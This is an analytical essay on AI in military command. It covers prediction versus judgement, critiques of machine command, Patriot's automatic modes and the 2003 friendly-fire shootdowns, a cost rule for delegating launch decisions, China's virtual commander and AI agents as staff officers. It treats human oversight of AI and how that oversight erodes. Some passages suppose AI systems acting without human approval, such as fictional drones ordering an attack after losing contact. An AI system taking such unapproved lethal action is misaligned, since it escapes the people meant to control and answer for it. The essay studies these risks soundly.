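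A fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine shows the difference between prediction and judgement. Maven reports with 98.7 percent confidence that a swarm of attack drones is over the Baltics, and it recommends lethal fire. The officer on duty hesitates because firing could start a wider war. Even if a better classifier raised the confidence to 99.9 percent, she would still have to decide whether to risk that war.

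In decision theory, the expected value of an action $a$ is

$$V(a)=\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of each possible situation $s$ and $u(a,s)$ is how good or bad the result would be. Prediction supplies $p$ and judgement supplies $u$.

In the simulated crossing, Plan A rushed the bridge and Plan B sent infantry over in boats. If there is a 70 percent chance that the enemy's tanks need six hours to arrive, Plan A succeeds 52 percent of the time and Plan B 59 percent. Two commanders might both score success at 100 points and a failed Plan A at minus 20. A failed Plan B strands the infantry on the far bank, which one commander scores at minus 20 and the other at minus 80.

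| What the staff knows about the tanks | Plan A | Plan B, if failure costs 20 | Plan B, if failure costs 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance that they need six hours | 42.4 | 50.8 | 26.2 |
| They certainly need six hours | 46 | 76 | 64 |
| They certainly need two hours | 34 | −8 | −62 |

With the uncertain forecast, the first commander chooses the boats and the second chooses the bridge. If a drone then establishes how long the tanks need, both choose the same plan. Better prediction can therefore make judgement matter less, at least in a single decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay allow for something like this, calling the overall effect of AI on decision-making "indeterminate" in a passage reproduced by the website OODA Loop. But some choices would remain even with a perfect forecast, such as whether to cross a day earlier if forty more people would certainly die as a result.

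Software could treat judgement as a prediction problem, using a commander's intent and a few hundred past choices to predict what that commander would prefer. This could work for much of what staffs do when they apply a known aim to a new case. Denzel's planners in Japan found that drafts tended to give every objective equal weight, but that may be a fault of the models available then. The prediction is useful only because the commander has the authority to set the aim. If the software predicts that the commander would accept forty deaths and the commander refuses, the prediction was wrong, and nobody would say that the commander had misjudged the aim.

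### Inference from few and novel cases

Hunter and Bowen (2023) are much more pessimistic in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*. They argue that decisions in war depend on abduction, that machine learning relies on induction, and that neither can replace the other. If so, more data and computing power will not help, and AI will be of little use in command at any level.

At the river, an officer can deduce that if the enemy opens a dam upstream, the low road will flood and tanks will not be able to use it. Induction generalises from past cases. If the enemy blew up the bridge at each of the last six crossings, it will probably do so again. Abduction looks for an explanation of a few odd facts. If the enemy's guns have moved uphill, its engineers have driven to the dam, and villagers are leading cattle away from the low ground, an officer may suspect that the enemy plans to flood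 the valley, though it has never done that before. *Awareness*, a paper on how people decide, gives medical diagnosis and detective work as examples of the same kind of reasoning.

Hunter and Bowen are right that commanders have to reason by abduction, but their inference from how a program learns to what it can do afterwards is weak. Doctors also learn from past patients, and nobody concludes that they can only generalise. The chatbot in Palantir's demonstration made a small abduction when it suggested that an armoured battalion might explain a pattern of equipment. It may have been wrong, but an analyst may be wrong too. In DASH 3, the best software produced workable plans for problems as unusual as a drifting Navy ship, although its developers had carefully prepared the documents.

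In the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College support Hunter and Bowen, and describe abduction as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". But a human commander can't know the unknowable either, and can only gamble. With abduction defined this way, the argument describes a limit on what anyone can know in war, and gives no reason to expect a human's gamble to turn out better than a machine's.

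Hunter and Bowen consider undecidability the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. They cite a 2019 proof by Churchill and colleagues about the card game Magic: The Gathering, which implies that no program can always work out who will win from a given position. War is surely no simpler. However, the proof rules out only a program that is always right. No commander meets that standard, and a brigade needs a good enough decision in time to act on it.

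Their evidence from actual contests is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on a machine. In February 2023 a human player beat a leading Go program, years after computers had overtaken the best professionals. In 2020 a program beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight, but Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that this shows much, because a simpler threat fooled the program after it had adapted to complicated ones. Developers can fix the weaknesses they know about, but an enemy will look for others, as it already does with human commanders. A weakness in a program is also present in every copy of it, whereas a trick that works against one general may fail against the next.

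### Orientation in the decision loop

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that orientation is the centre of Boyd's fuller version of the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd wrote that orientation "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". It includes a person's inherited traits, culture and experience as well as new information. In Johnson's view, people misread Boyd when they treat the loop as a sequence of stages and conclude that a faster machine at each stage would make the whole loop faster.

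Suppose two officers watch the same film of vehicles leaving a bridge. One fought this enemy last year and saw it fake a retreat, so she searches the woods beside the road for hidden guns. The other counts the vehicles. They are already observing different things, and speeding up the film would not help the second officer, who is looking in the wrong place.

Johnson adds that war is non-linear, so a small event can have a very large effect, and that it is a contest with an enemy who reacts. Machine predictions also tend to get worse where data are sparse, as they are for nuclear war, or have been manipulated. He concludes that AI cannot reliably complement, let alone replace, human understanding of the strategic environment.

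That conclusion is too strong for the premises. Human commanders also find non-linear events hard to predict. Johnson admits this, and claims only that people have "a sporting chance" of sound political and ethical judgement. No living commander has fought a nuclear war either, so the lack of data is a good reason to distrust confident generals as well as confident machines.

The argument about orientation is better, although it doesn't quite show that machines lack an orientation. Training text, instructions and objectives all affect what a model treats as important. In one of Fitoussi's experiments, how likely Claude Sonnet 5.5 was to strike depended on which country it was playing. A headquarters that automates the loop therefore takes on an orientation that nobody there chose and that may be hard to detect from the model's answers. Better models and tests could reduce the problem, but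 somebody with authority would still have to decide what orientation the software should have.

Johnson also doubts that armed forces can contain the risk by limiting AI to small tactical decisions. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's study of accidents in systems where parts interact in unforeseen ways and failures spread quickly. For example, shelling a barge at the river on software's recommendation could cause a diplomatic crisis if the barge belongs to a neutral country. Better information can also tempt generals to make decisions that they should leave to junior officers. A division commander with a live view of the crossing may start directing single companies, and overrule an officer who can see that the ford is too soft for tanks. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, which continues Johnson's argument, therefore asks senior commanders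 to reconsider how they distribute authority.

Even so, Johnson accepts that automation is generally useful when the information is good and the judgements are precise and fairly predictable. These conditions nearly hold for assigning pilots to flights, but not for guessing why an enemy has left a bridge.

### Coup d'œil

Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian general and theorist of war, used the French phrase *coup d'œil*, "a glance", for the ability to quickly discover a truth that ordinary minds miss or reach only after long reflection. He also thought it impossible to build a model of the art of war for commanders to rely on, since "talent and genius operate outside the rules". Goldfarb and Lindsay's earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), opens with that passage.

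Some people argue that no machine can have genius, because machines follow rules and genius goes beyond them. This simple argument works fairly well against the early rule-based decision aids, but less well against neural networks, because nobody writes down the rules by which they recognise a position. In board games, the contrast between human and machine has faded. According to *Computers and chess masters*, human players concentrate on a few promising moves, whereas the machine that the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed would have searched exhaustively. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, learned to pick out promising moves before searching further. Within the game this is a kind of coup d'œil, although it gives no reason to think the same program could read a battlefield.

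Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders need coup d'œil when information is incomplete or deceptive, and that relying on AI takes away the practice that develops it. They blame this on automation bias and two other effects. They do not claim that machines make worse recommendations.

"Algorithmic monoculture" occurs when different units rely on the same model. If two neighbouring brigades have different staffs, one may see a withdrawal at the bridge and the other a trap, and the disagreement gives them a reason to send a drone. If both use the same model, they may make the same mistake, and the enemy has to deceive only one program. "Delegated infopolitik" occurs when political and ethical choices are hidden in the design of a system. For example, an engineer may decide how heavily a one-hour delay counts against damage to a clinic, and the commander who receives the resulting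 ranking may never learn that anyone made that choice.

None of this depends on a fixed limit in the machine, and a better machine could even make the loss of skill worse, because officers would have less reason to disagree with it. There is still little evidence of this loss in military staffs. Chess players train constantly with programs that can beat them and have not forgotten how to play, but they also play tournaments without help. If the comparison holds, regular exercises without the software would protect officers' judgement better than weaker software would. A force would need that judgement most when jamming or a damaged network cut off the machine.

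### Whether human commanders are better

Many of these arguments compare a real machine with an ideal commander, but for a practical decision the machine only has to do better than the commander actually available. Real commanders also generalise from past cases. Gallitelli observes that military reasoning combines deduction, for instance from the enemy's doctrine, with induction from the enemy's recent operations, and that induction can never give certainty. Armies also promote people who are good at peacetime administration, and a commander on night duty may have slept for only three hours.

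Research on bail suggests when a machine's judgement might be better than a person's. Judges have to predict which defendants will fail to appear in court if released. According to The Jerusalem Post, the economist Ashesh Rambachan found that the average judge made systematic prediction mistakes on 24 percent of defendants when the analysis took account of race and whether the charge was a felony. Replacing the judges with an algorithmic rule would improve outcomes by 20 percent on the study's measures. Rambachan explains that the result depends on whether the harm from people misusing information that the algorithm also has outweighs the benefit of useful information that only they have.

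A brigade commander has a good deal of private information, which may include knowing that one battalion's officers no longer trust each other or having heard doubt in a captain's voice on the radio. Officers could record some of this for the software, but few would want to put it in a database. The bigger difference from bail decisions is that courts have many past cases with a clear outcome, since the defendant either appeared or didn't, while no comparable set of records exists for river crossings.

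At the US Army War College, Gerras and Hill argue that military AI is poised to surpass even the most experienced human commanders. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) ask what a commander should do when a machine recommends a strategy that looks wrong in light of experience. They begin with the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in which General Ulysses Grant marched his army past the Confederate stronghold on the far side of the Mississippi, crossed downstream and struck inland with a precarious supply line. His friend General William Sherman had advised against the plan, but Vicksburg surrendered on 4 July.

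Because brilliant and foolish plans can both look foolish, a commander who cannot follow a machine's reasoning needs some other ground for trust, such as a record of past success. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* points out that asking whether a system is reliable works reasonably well when it classifies objects or summarises reports, but less well when it drafts plans or predicts what an enemy will do. Vicksburg happened only once, so nobody can say how often Grant's plan would have worked. For the same reason, nobody can yet show that a machine would command a campaign better or worse than a person.

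### Improvement since the arguments appeared

The sceptics wrote about much weaker systems than today's. In 2023 Hunter and Bowen set general AI aside in an endnote as something that existed only in science fiction, with no known research programme that could lead to it. That was a reasonable way to limit the scope of an article about machine learning, but it is less useful now that headquarters use general-purpose models for intelligence reports, planning and code. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, notes in *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) that Anthropic's models write as much as 80 percent of the company's code.

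Much of that code must solve problems that do not appear in the same form in the training data, so the figure is evidence against the idea that a learned model can only repeat old cases. However, the company measured this itself, and programming suits machines unusually well because tests can often show within seconds whether code works. In the Air Force's MASH experiment in May 2026, which involved work closer to command, one team worked several times faster than it had a week before.

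In 2026 tests by Jensen and colleagues, models often answered the same escalation question differently when asked again. A commander who changed course that often for no reason would soon lose the staff's confidence. Barry and Wilcox want to solve this with deterministic systems, which give the same output for the same input. Such systems suit calculations such as the time and fuel an infantry brigade needs to reach its objective. On escalation decisions, they would be consistent but might give the same bad advice every time.

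Claims that a model will never manage a certain kind of task have become risky. It is just as risky to assume that a model will do a task dependably because it has done it once, and a commander needs dependable performance.

### Lacey and the last order

Lacey thinks that the quality of human judgement will soon matter less than its speed. He predicts that after 2030 AI will control military operations entirely, at least in the decisive early battles, and that any country which keeps people "in the loop" or even supervising from outside it will lose. An earlier article, *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, also imagined a battlefield that human cognition could no longer cope with. Lacey's argument has three main premises:

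1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do every cognitive task at least as well as people, will arrive by about 2035. Failing that, systems that are nearly as capable within warfare will arrive sooner.
2. When both sides have such systems, combat will move faster than human thought.
3. A side that slows its machines so that people can intervene will lose its forces while it waits.

In Lacey's scenario, each side launches millions of drones while software agents attack computers and satellites. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 attacking the first, an agent reassigns some of the remaining drones. Higher-level agents move forces between regions and might abandon operations in the Taiwan Strait. People decide whether to start the war, although the systems may defend themselves without permission if the enemy strikes first. Otherwise, people exercise command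 in advance by writing the commander's intent, which Lacey calls "humanity's last order".

The premise about AGI rests largely on forecasts by people who run AI companies. Lacey's fallback claim, that AI built for war may arrive "before Christmas", has little support. He argues that recorded exercises, tests and simulations have given the US military ideal training data. But exercises don't involve a real enemy, and planners still have trouble finding out which pilots are qualified to carry a missile.

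The premise about speed is true of some kinds of fighting. Nobody can approve each response to an attack on a computer network, and the Patriot and Aegis air defences have had automatic modes for decades. The premise is much less convincing for larger decisions. A drone that flies at 150 kilometres an hour takes 40 minutes to cover 100 kilometres, and ships need days to move between regions. A general would have time to think about whether to abandon the Taiwan Strait. The war Lacey cites as evidence also ran at a pace people could follow. More than 13,000 strikes in 38 days is about one every four minutes, shared among all the staffs involved.

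The US Army keeps a commander's intent to a brief paragraph because no plan can cover everything. Lacey expects the intent in his last order to run to tens of thousands of pages, including the moral limits that commanders used to take for granted. At two minutes a page, reading 20,000 pages would take about 17 working weeks, so commanders would have to sign orders they had not read. A text of that length would almost certainly contradict itself somewhere, and the agents would have to decide which passage mattered more, although the document was supposed to supply that judgement.

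Lacey also expects that AGI systems may "prove brittle" when they meet something outside their training data, and that soldiers may have to finish the war on the ground. This is close to Hunter and Bowen's objection. It is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the side with people in control must lose, since an enemy that knew nobody was supervising its opponent's system would try to create situations outside the system's training data. Victory also depends on more than arithmetic, although Lacey calls war "mathematical attrition". Gallitelli retells an apocryphal story from the Vietnam War in which a card reading "You won in 1965" is waiting for officials when they return to their computer.

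### Cannot and should not

If Lacey were right about speed, people would no longer be able to judge in time, but that would not mean that machines judge well. Armed forces might have to hand decisions to software that they considered worse than a rested human commander.

Someone can believe that a machine would choose better plans and still object to its taking command. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's worry about political choices hidden in software applies even if the software makes no mistakes. The same is true of the point in a War on the Rocks article that an AI agent, unlike a person, does not become answerable by being put in a position. Johnson has written separately about the moral and psychological side of this as the "AI commander problem".

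Claims about what software can do need different evidence from claims about what it should be allowed to do. Officers can test whether software recognises a trap at a bridge by setting a hundred different traps in exercises and counting how many it finds. No score on those exercises would refute the claim that software should not decide how many soldiers to risk. An objection based only on what machines cannot do may no longer hold once a later model passes the test.

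## Giving a machine authority to command

Since at least 1991, armed forces have let machines decide when to launch air-defence missiles, but they have delegated much less elsewhere. The word "autonomous" is too vague to describe this difference, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what it means even for weapons. It is clearer to ask what a person still has to do before the machine's decision takes effect.

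### A scale of delegation

| Degree | What the machine does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Recommends something, and a person gives any order | Maven's ranking of weapons for a target |
| Acting after approval | Carries out an action once a person agrees | Patriot air defence in semi-automatic mode |
| Acting unless vetoed | Goes ahead unless a person stops it in time | Patriot in automatic mode |
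| Acting within preset limits | Acts alone under conditions that people set beforehand | The automatic mode of the US Navy's Aegis air defence |
| Directing human subordinates | Tells people what to do | Warehouse software; China's "virtual commander", in war games only |

Military writers usually call a person who must approve a machine's decisions "in the loop" and a person who can veto them "on the loop". Directing people differs from the rest of the scale because it concerns who receives the order rather than who checks it. A program could direct a supply company with an officer approving each instruction, or with nobody checking.

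The same equipment can operate with different degrees of autonomy. The American C-RAM, a radar-controlled gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, can engage targets by itself. According to Sparrow and Henschke's *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), doctrine nevertheless requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that this person rarely overrides the system, in which case C-RAM operates almost autonomously in practice despite the requirement.

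Machines have begun to direct soldiers in training. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how the US Army's Command and General Staff College used language models in a large-scale combat exercise in the 2025 school year. The models played a higher headquarters, which is where a staff's orders normally come from. But the students risked only a bad exercise, and their instructors could step in.

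### Automatic modes in Patriot and Aegis

Patriot, which the US Army has fielded since 1984, defends against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, its software detects and classifies a target, and an operator must authorise the launch. In automatic mode, it launches unless an operator stops it. Aegis, which defends ships, has an automatic mode that fires at targets meeting conditions the crew has chosen, such as a certain speed and direction of approach.

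Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an older system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard was designed for nuclear war, when tolerance for mistakes would have been very high, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where it has to tell enemy missiles from friendly jets.

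Hawley is a US Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. His early studies found its automatic logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because people could not work through all the steps of engaging an Iraqi Scud missile in the time available. The Al Hussein, Iraq's longer-range version of the Scud, had a flight time of only six to seven minutes, according to a presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), and a crew has less time than that because the radar must first find the missile. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but no friendly aircraft was lost, and the Army came to trust automatic mode. It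 then reduced the training and experience of its crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble, but by his account it had no effect.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The software classified the first, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery checked electronically whether the aircraft was friendly, then fired in self-defence. Three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website.

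Three minutes is long enough for a telephone call, so speed alone does not explain the mistake. Hawley blames training that was mostly rote drills and a command climate in which crews were supposed to trust the system without question. According to the MIT presentation, both shootdowns are believed to have happened in automatic mode, but The Cove's account of the Tornado suggests that the system's crew took a more active part. If so, requiring the crew to approve each launch would have protected the Tornado no better than allowing them to veto it.

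After that, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it.

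The officer either did not know that this ordinary order would let the machine fire alone or forgot in the rush. Nobody had decided at that moment to give it that authority. A safer design would have required the operator to state separately that the system could launch without approval.

People also misidentified targets in that campaign. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports a third incident, in which an American jet fired on a Patriot radar unit.

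After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile could land before permission arrived. By luck, Iraq fired no more of them. He still considers a high degree of automation clearly necessary against a large salvo of missiles, which could overwhelm operators who insist on controlling each launch. But he no longer believes that people can reliably supervise such a system, because they are poor at staying alert through long periods when nothing happens. He writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" a fully automated one.

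### When delegation pays

A simple rule for delegation compares two expected costs. Let $E$ be the cost of the machine errors that human review would have prevented, and $W$ the cost of waiting for the review. Delegation pays when

$$E < W.$$

For a missile alarm, suppose that

$$E=(1-q)\,r\,F \qquad\text{and}\qquad W=q\,w\,M.$$

Here $q$ is the probability that a real missile triggered the alarm; otherwise, a friendly aircraft did. Review catches a share $r$ of the false alarms, and $F$ is the harm from shooting down a friendly aircraft. When the alarm is real, $w$ is the probability that review delays the launch until it is too late, and $M$ is the harm from the missile getting through.

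Suppose, for illustration, that $r$ is 80 percent, $w$ is 30 percent, a friendly aircraft carries two people, and a missile that gets through kills ten. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that an interceptor launched in time always hits and that review never rejects a real missile.

| What is in the sky | Real alarms | $E$, lives per alarm | $W$, lives per alarm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
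| A missile salvo, few friendly aircraft | 95% | 0.08 | 2.85 | Delegate |
| Many friendly aircraft, few missiles | 10% | 1.44 | 0.30 | Review |

The software and the crew are the same in both rows. The two modes perform equally well when about 35 percent of the alarms are real, so a battery that was right to switch to automatic on Monday may need to switch back before Thursday if that share changes.

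Iraq in 2003 was much closer to the second row. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon task force that counted nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, there would have been about 41 false alarms and 9 real ones. With only 18 percent of the alarms real, review would have been better. At one mistake in 10,000, about 69 percent would have been real, and the rule would have favoured delegation. These figures are only a rough guide, because not every sortie passed near a battery. They suggest that a commander needs to know the error rate very precisely, and a test with a few hundred friendly aircraft could easily miss the difference between these two rates.

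In December 2024, a US Navy ship mistook an American Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

For ordering an offensive, the answer is usually the opposite. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software orders a division to attack at once, and that a proper review would take three hours. The software's order is badly wrong 10 percent of the time, review catches half of these errors, and a badly wrong attack kills 400 people. Then $E$ is 0.10 × 0.5 × 400 = 20 lives. If the enemy uses the three hours to dig in, and this causes an average of 6 more deaths, the general should wait for the review. Delegation would save lives only if the software's error rate fell below 3 percent.

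Nobody knows the error rate of command software. Testers can fly friendly aircraft past a radar many times and count the mistakes, but they cannot repeat an offensive, and a simulated one depends on assumptions about the enemy. A general can also reduce the delay caused by reviewing a plan. During the staff's review, software could send warning orders and move fuel forward, since the general can reverse both if the plan is rejected. A missile crew has much less ability to divide its decision into steps.

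The rule can make delegation look justified merely because reviewers do their job badly, for instance after an armed force has let them become careless. If the crew in the second row of the table caught only 5 percent of the false alarms, $E$ would fall to 0.09 and delegation would appear worthwhile, even though the machine would be no safer than before. The crew would be adding delay without much protection, and the sensible response would be to train it better or give it better information before handing over the decision.

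Someone also has to set $F$ and $M$, which includes deciding whether a pilot's life counts the same as the life of a person in the city below. The rule applies only to decisions that people are willing to let a machine make.

Lacey's claim that any side which pauses for people will lose its forces implies that $W$ is enormous for almost every decision, but it is enormous only for some. American policy is moving a little in his direction on equipment. In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, and required a signed explanation for any refused request (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The memorandum speeds up approval of the equipment but does not change the rules on when to fire.

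### The Chinese virtual commander

The best-known attempt to put a machine in overall command is a "virtual commander" in a laboratory at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University in Shijiazhuang. The program held supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the Chinese military. A team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing described it in a Chinese peer-reviewed journal in May 2024, and Chen reported on it later that year in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*.

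Its purpose was fairly modest. NTD's *US Grapples With AI Policy as China Threat Looms* says the college wanted to run large exercises when senior officers were too busy to take part. The program therefore had to behave like a plausible Chinese general, and the team gave it human faults as well as human experience. Its designers could vary its personality. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, they also made it forget things by limiting the size of its knowledge base.

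It is strange to treat a program built to be forgetful as the best possible commander. The experiment shows that software can act as commander in a simulation, which is useful for training a staff. The press accounts give no results against human generals, and the significance of any such results would depend on how closely the war game resembled war. Chen writes that the team confined the program to the laboratory, because the Communist Party's rule that "the Party commands the gun" reserves the power to mobilise the military for the Party's Central Military Commission.

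China's official military newspaper has continued to take much the same position on AI since then. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the newspaper's articles by keyword and found that the number explicitly giving the final decision to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of this increase reflects overall coverage of AI, which grew by a factor of 2.6. Nothing appears in the newspaper without authorisation, so the counts are evidence of the official position but weak evidence of what officers privately believe.

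Lim thinks China's leader, Xi Jinping, may want something other than speed from an AI commander. By early 2026, Xi's purges had reduced the Central Military Commission from seven members to two, neither of whom had commanded in the field. Lim cites other researchers who argue that the leadership may use decision-support software to make up for officers it considers weak. This is an inference about motives, and it does not show that any Chinese program commands real troops. But speed is not the only attraction of an AI commander, since a ruler who distrusts his generals may prefer a machine that has no ambitions of its own.

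Lim also explains why that could go badly. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and software that plans from their reports will plan with forces that don't exist. This would be less of a problem for systems that rely mainly on radar or sonar.

### The AI commander nobody appointed

Johnson worries more about machines that come to command without being appointed. In an essay for the European Leadership Network, he defines the "AI commander" problem: if armed forces automate the decision loop, AI will become a de facto strategic actor, by human choice or by accident. In *The AI Commander* (2024), he asks whether such systems would then also own the decisions they automate.

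The essay uses an invented war over Taiwan in 2027 to illustrate the problem. Chinese drones are low on battery power and out of contact with headquarters when a group of underwater drones alerts them to an American aircraft carrier, and they order an attack on it without human involvement. The United States sends a bomber against a Chinese naval base that houses nuclear-armed submarines. China strikes American bases in Japan and Guam and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii.

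The drones' decision is the turning point, but people make most of the later decisions. The Pentagon authorises the bomber, and Beijing misreads it as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. Johnson's story is therefore better evidence that a small decision by a machine can present governments with a crisis than that machines would run it. The story also suggests that somebody should decide, before drones take off, what they are allowed to attack if they lose contact. A rule against attacking a third country's ships would have prevented the first step in this crisis.

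Johnson similarly recommends extensive testing, narrow authority for AI systems, human approval of critical strategic decisions, and clear rules for how the systems act in different situations. He accepts that these measures would reduce the problem without removing it. They deal better with authority that people deliberately give a machine than with authority that builds up through habit.

### Minotaur teams

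Sparrow and Henschke explain how that habit could form. Paul Scharre, an influential writer on autonomous weapons, had described the ideal team of people and machines as a centaur, with a human head directing a machine's body. Sparrow and Henschke expect many teams to be more like a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body. The machine would set the goals and choose the targets, and people would do the physical work.

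The argument is based on uneven technical progress. Software has become good at sorting data and ranking targets, while robots still handle mud, rubble and awkward objects poorly. It may therefore be easier to replace the officer who chooses a howitzer's target than the soldiers who tow the gun into an orchard and load it. In Amazon's warehouses, programs already direct workers to the items they must fetch. The programs choose storage locations that make collection quickest, so the workers could not find the goods unaided.

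A squad could reach the same point by small steps. Suppose its soldiers wear headsets that mark possible threats, as the US Army hopes they will. The software has data from drones that the soldiers can't see, and it is usually right. The sergeant's authority hasn't changed, but ignoring a warning puts the squad at risk, and the sergeant will have to explain that decision if someone dies. Obeying the headset becomes the only choice that is easy to defend. Eventually, Sparrow and Henschke argue, the software's advice has the psychological force of an order, and perhaps the institutional force too.

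They think there are strong moral reasons to accept such teams. If machine direction wins battles and prevents friendly fire, refusing it means more soldiers die. They also raise two objections. The first draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that people must never treat others merely as means. A machine that sends soldiers to die can hardly show them the respect this requires. The second draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if they live under arbitrary power. A machine's power over soldiers might always be arbitrary, because a machine cannot take part in giving and answering reasons.

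Sparrow and Henschke reply that human officers also use soldiers for larger purposes, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. But people who agreed to obey human officers have not obviously agreed to obey software. A government could tell future recruits that software may command them, but that would not help with conscripts, who did not agree to obey either one.

They do not settle the matter, but they point out that if it is wrong for a machine to tell people what to do, it is hard to see how it could be acceptable for a machine to kill them. Existing automatic defences are easier to justify because they are mostly meant to destroy missiles and shells, although they also killed the three airmen in 2003.

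Whether a machine is in charge also depends on the level of command being considered. An AI that leads a squad may take its orders from a human captain. Even if an AI commanded a country's armed forces, civilian leaders would presumably set its aims.

### The battlegroup commander's digital twin

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes how a similar change might work in a battlegroup, a force of about 600 to 1,200 soldiers from several branches. The article, which is not an official plan, imagines an agent called "Niner+", after the radio callsign that Western armies often give a battlegroup's commander.

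Niner+ trains alongside one officer for years. It learns that this officer tends, for example, to push tanks further than their fuel allows, and gives a warning in time to slow down. It also checks the commander's intent against orders from above, tests plans tens of thousands of times and plays the enemy. It only gives advice. (The article describes the human as "on the loop", although the officer makes every decision, which is one more reason to avoid that phrase.)

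The practical problems are considerable. A commander usually leads from near the front, where there is little electricity, and a data link to the agent would emit signals that the enemy could locate. An officer who depends on the agent might stay back at headquarters to use it, and soldiers notice when their commander is absent from the front.

The article's most interesting problems come from trust. Suppose Niner+ disagrees with the battlegroup's intelligence officer, a young captain whom the commander met six weeks ago. The commander has worked with the agent for years and will probably believe it over the captain. After a few such disagreements, the captain may stop arguing, and the staff would lose influence even though nobody had reduced its role.

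Then an enemy shell kills the commander. The next officer in line takes over and inherits an agent that has learned about the battlegroup, the plan and the dead commander's way of thinking. Discarding it mid-battle would waste years of learning. But according to the article, if the new commander follows its advice instinctively, the agent is de facto in command. Its advice would also reflect the dead commander's habits, including an appetite for risk that the new commander may not share.

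An army could prepare for this fairly easily. It could require the deputy to train with the agent, or switch to a standard version of the agent when a commander dies. In exercises, it could also simulate the commander's death, then give the successor a bad recommendation to see how they respond.

### Agents as subordinates and staff officers

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, instead wants commanders to treat AI agents as subordinates, each with a mission, an intent and a record of what it is qualified to do. People would keep responsibility for everything the agents did. His experience comes from a hobby in which dozens of agents in his basement, which he calls his task force, look for underpriced computer hardware, even when he is unreachable. He loses his own money when they fail.

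Nichols admits that a basement is a poor guide to a battle, but his approach to qualifications would transfer well. He cites test results in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice on a ten-second task. A commander can trust a sergeant who can plan a week's convoys to read a timetable, but can't make the same assumption about an agent and would have to test it on each kind of task separately.

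Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, which also affects the delegation rule. A division can absorb a 3 percent error rate if the errors are spread randomly among a hundred units. If all hundred are wrong at once 3 percent of the time, the average error rate is the same, but the division may lose the battle.

Nichols proposes starting with about half a dozen experimental units, each made up of agents and ten people. They would carry out real intelligence and cyber missions for a year, without using physical force. Each unit would record the model versions, the orders, the tasks that agents gave one another and every human intervention. These records may be the most valuable part of the experiment, because there is almost no public evidence on how agents behave during long military missions.

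The Pentagon's Agent Network project is also meant to develop agents for battle management. On 30 September 2026, the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. A human four-star officer will lead the command, which will build and supply autonomous systems for the rest of the military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

David Petraeus, a retired American general and former CIA director, expects "agentic AI staff officers" by 2030. They would "never sleep, never eat, never take a break", he said in remarks that TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026) reported in October. He also expects the beginnings of "autonomous systems of autonomous systems", in which a central program receives data from unmanned sensors and directs unmanned weapons with little or no human involvement.

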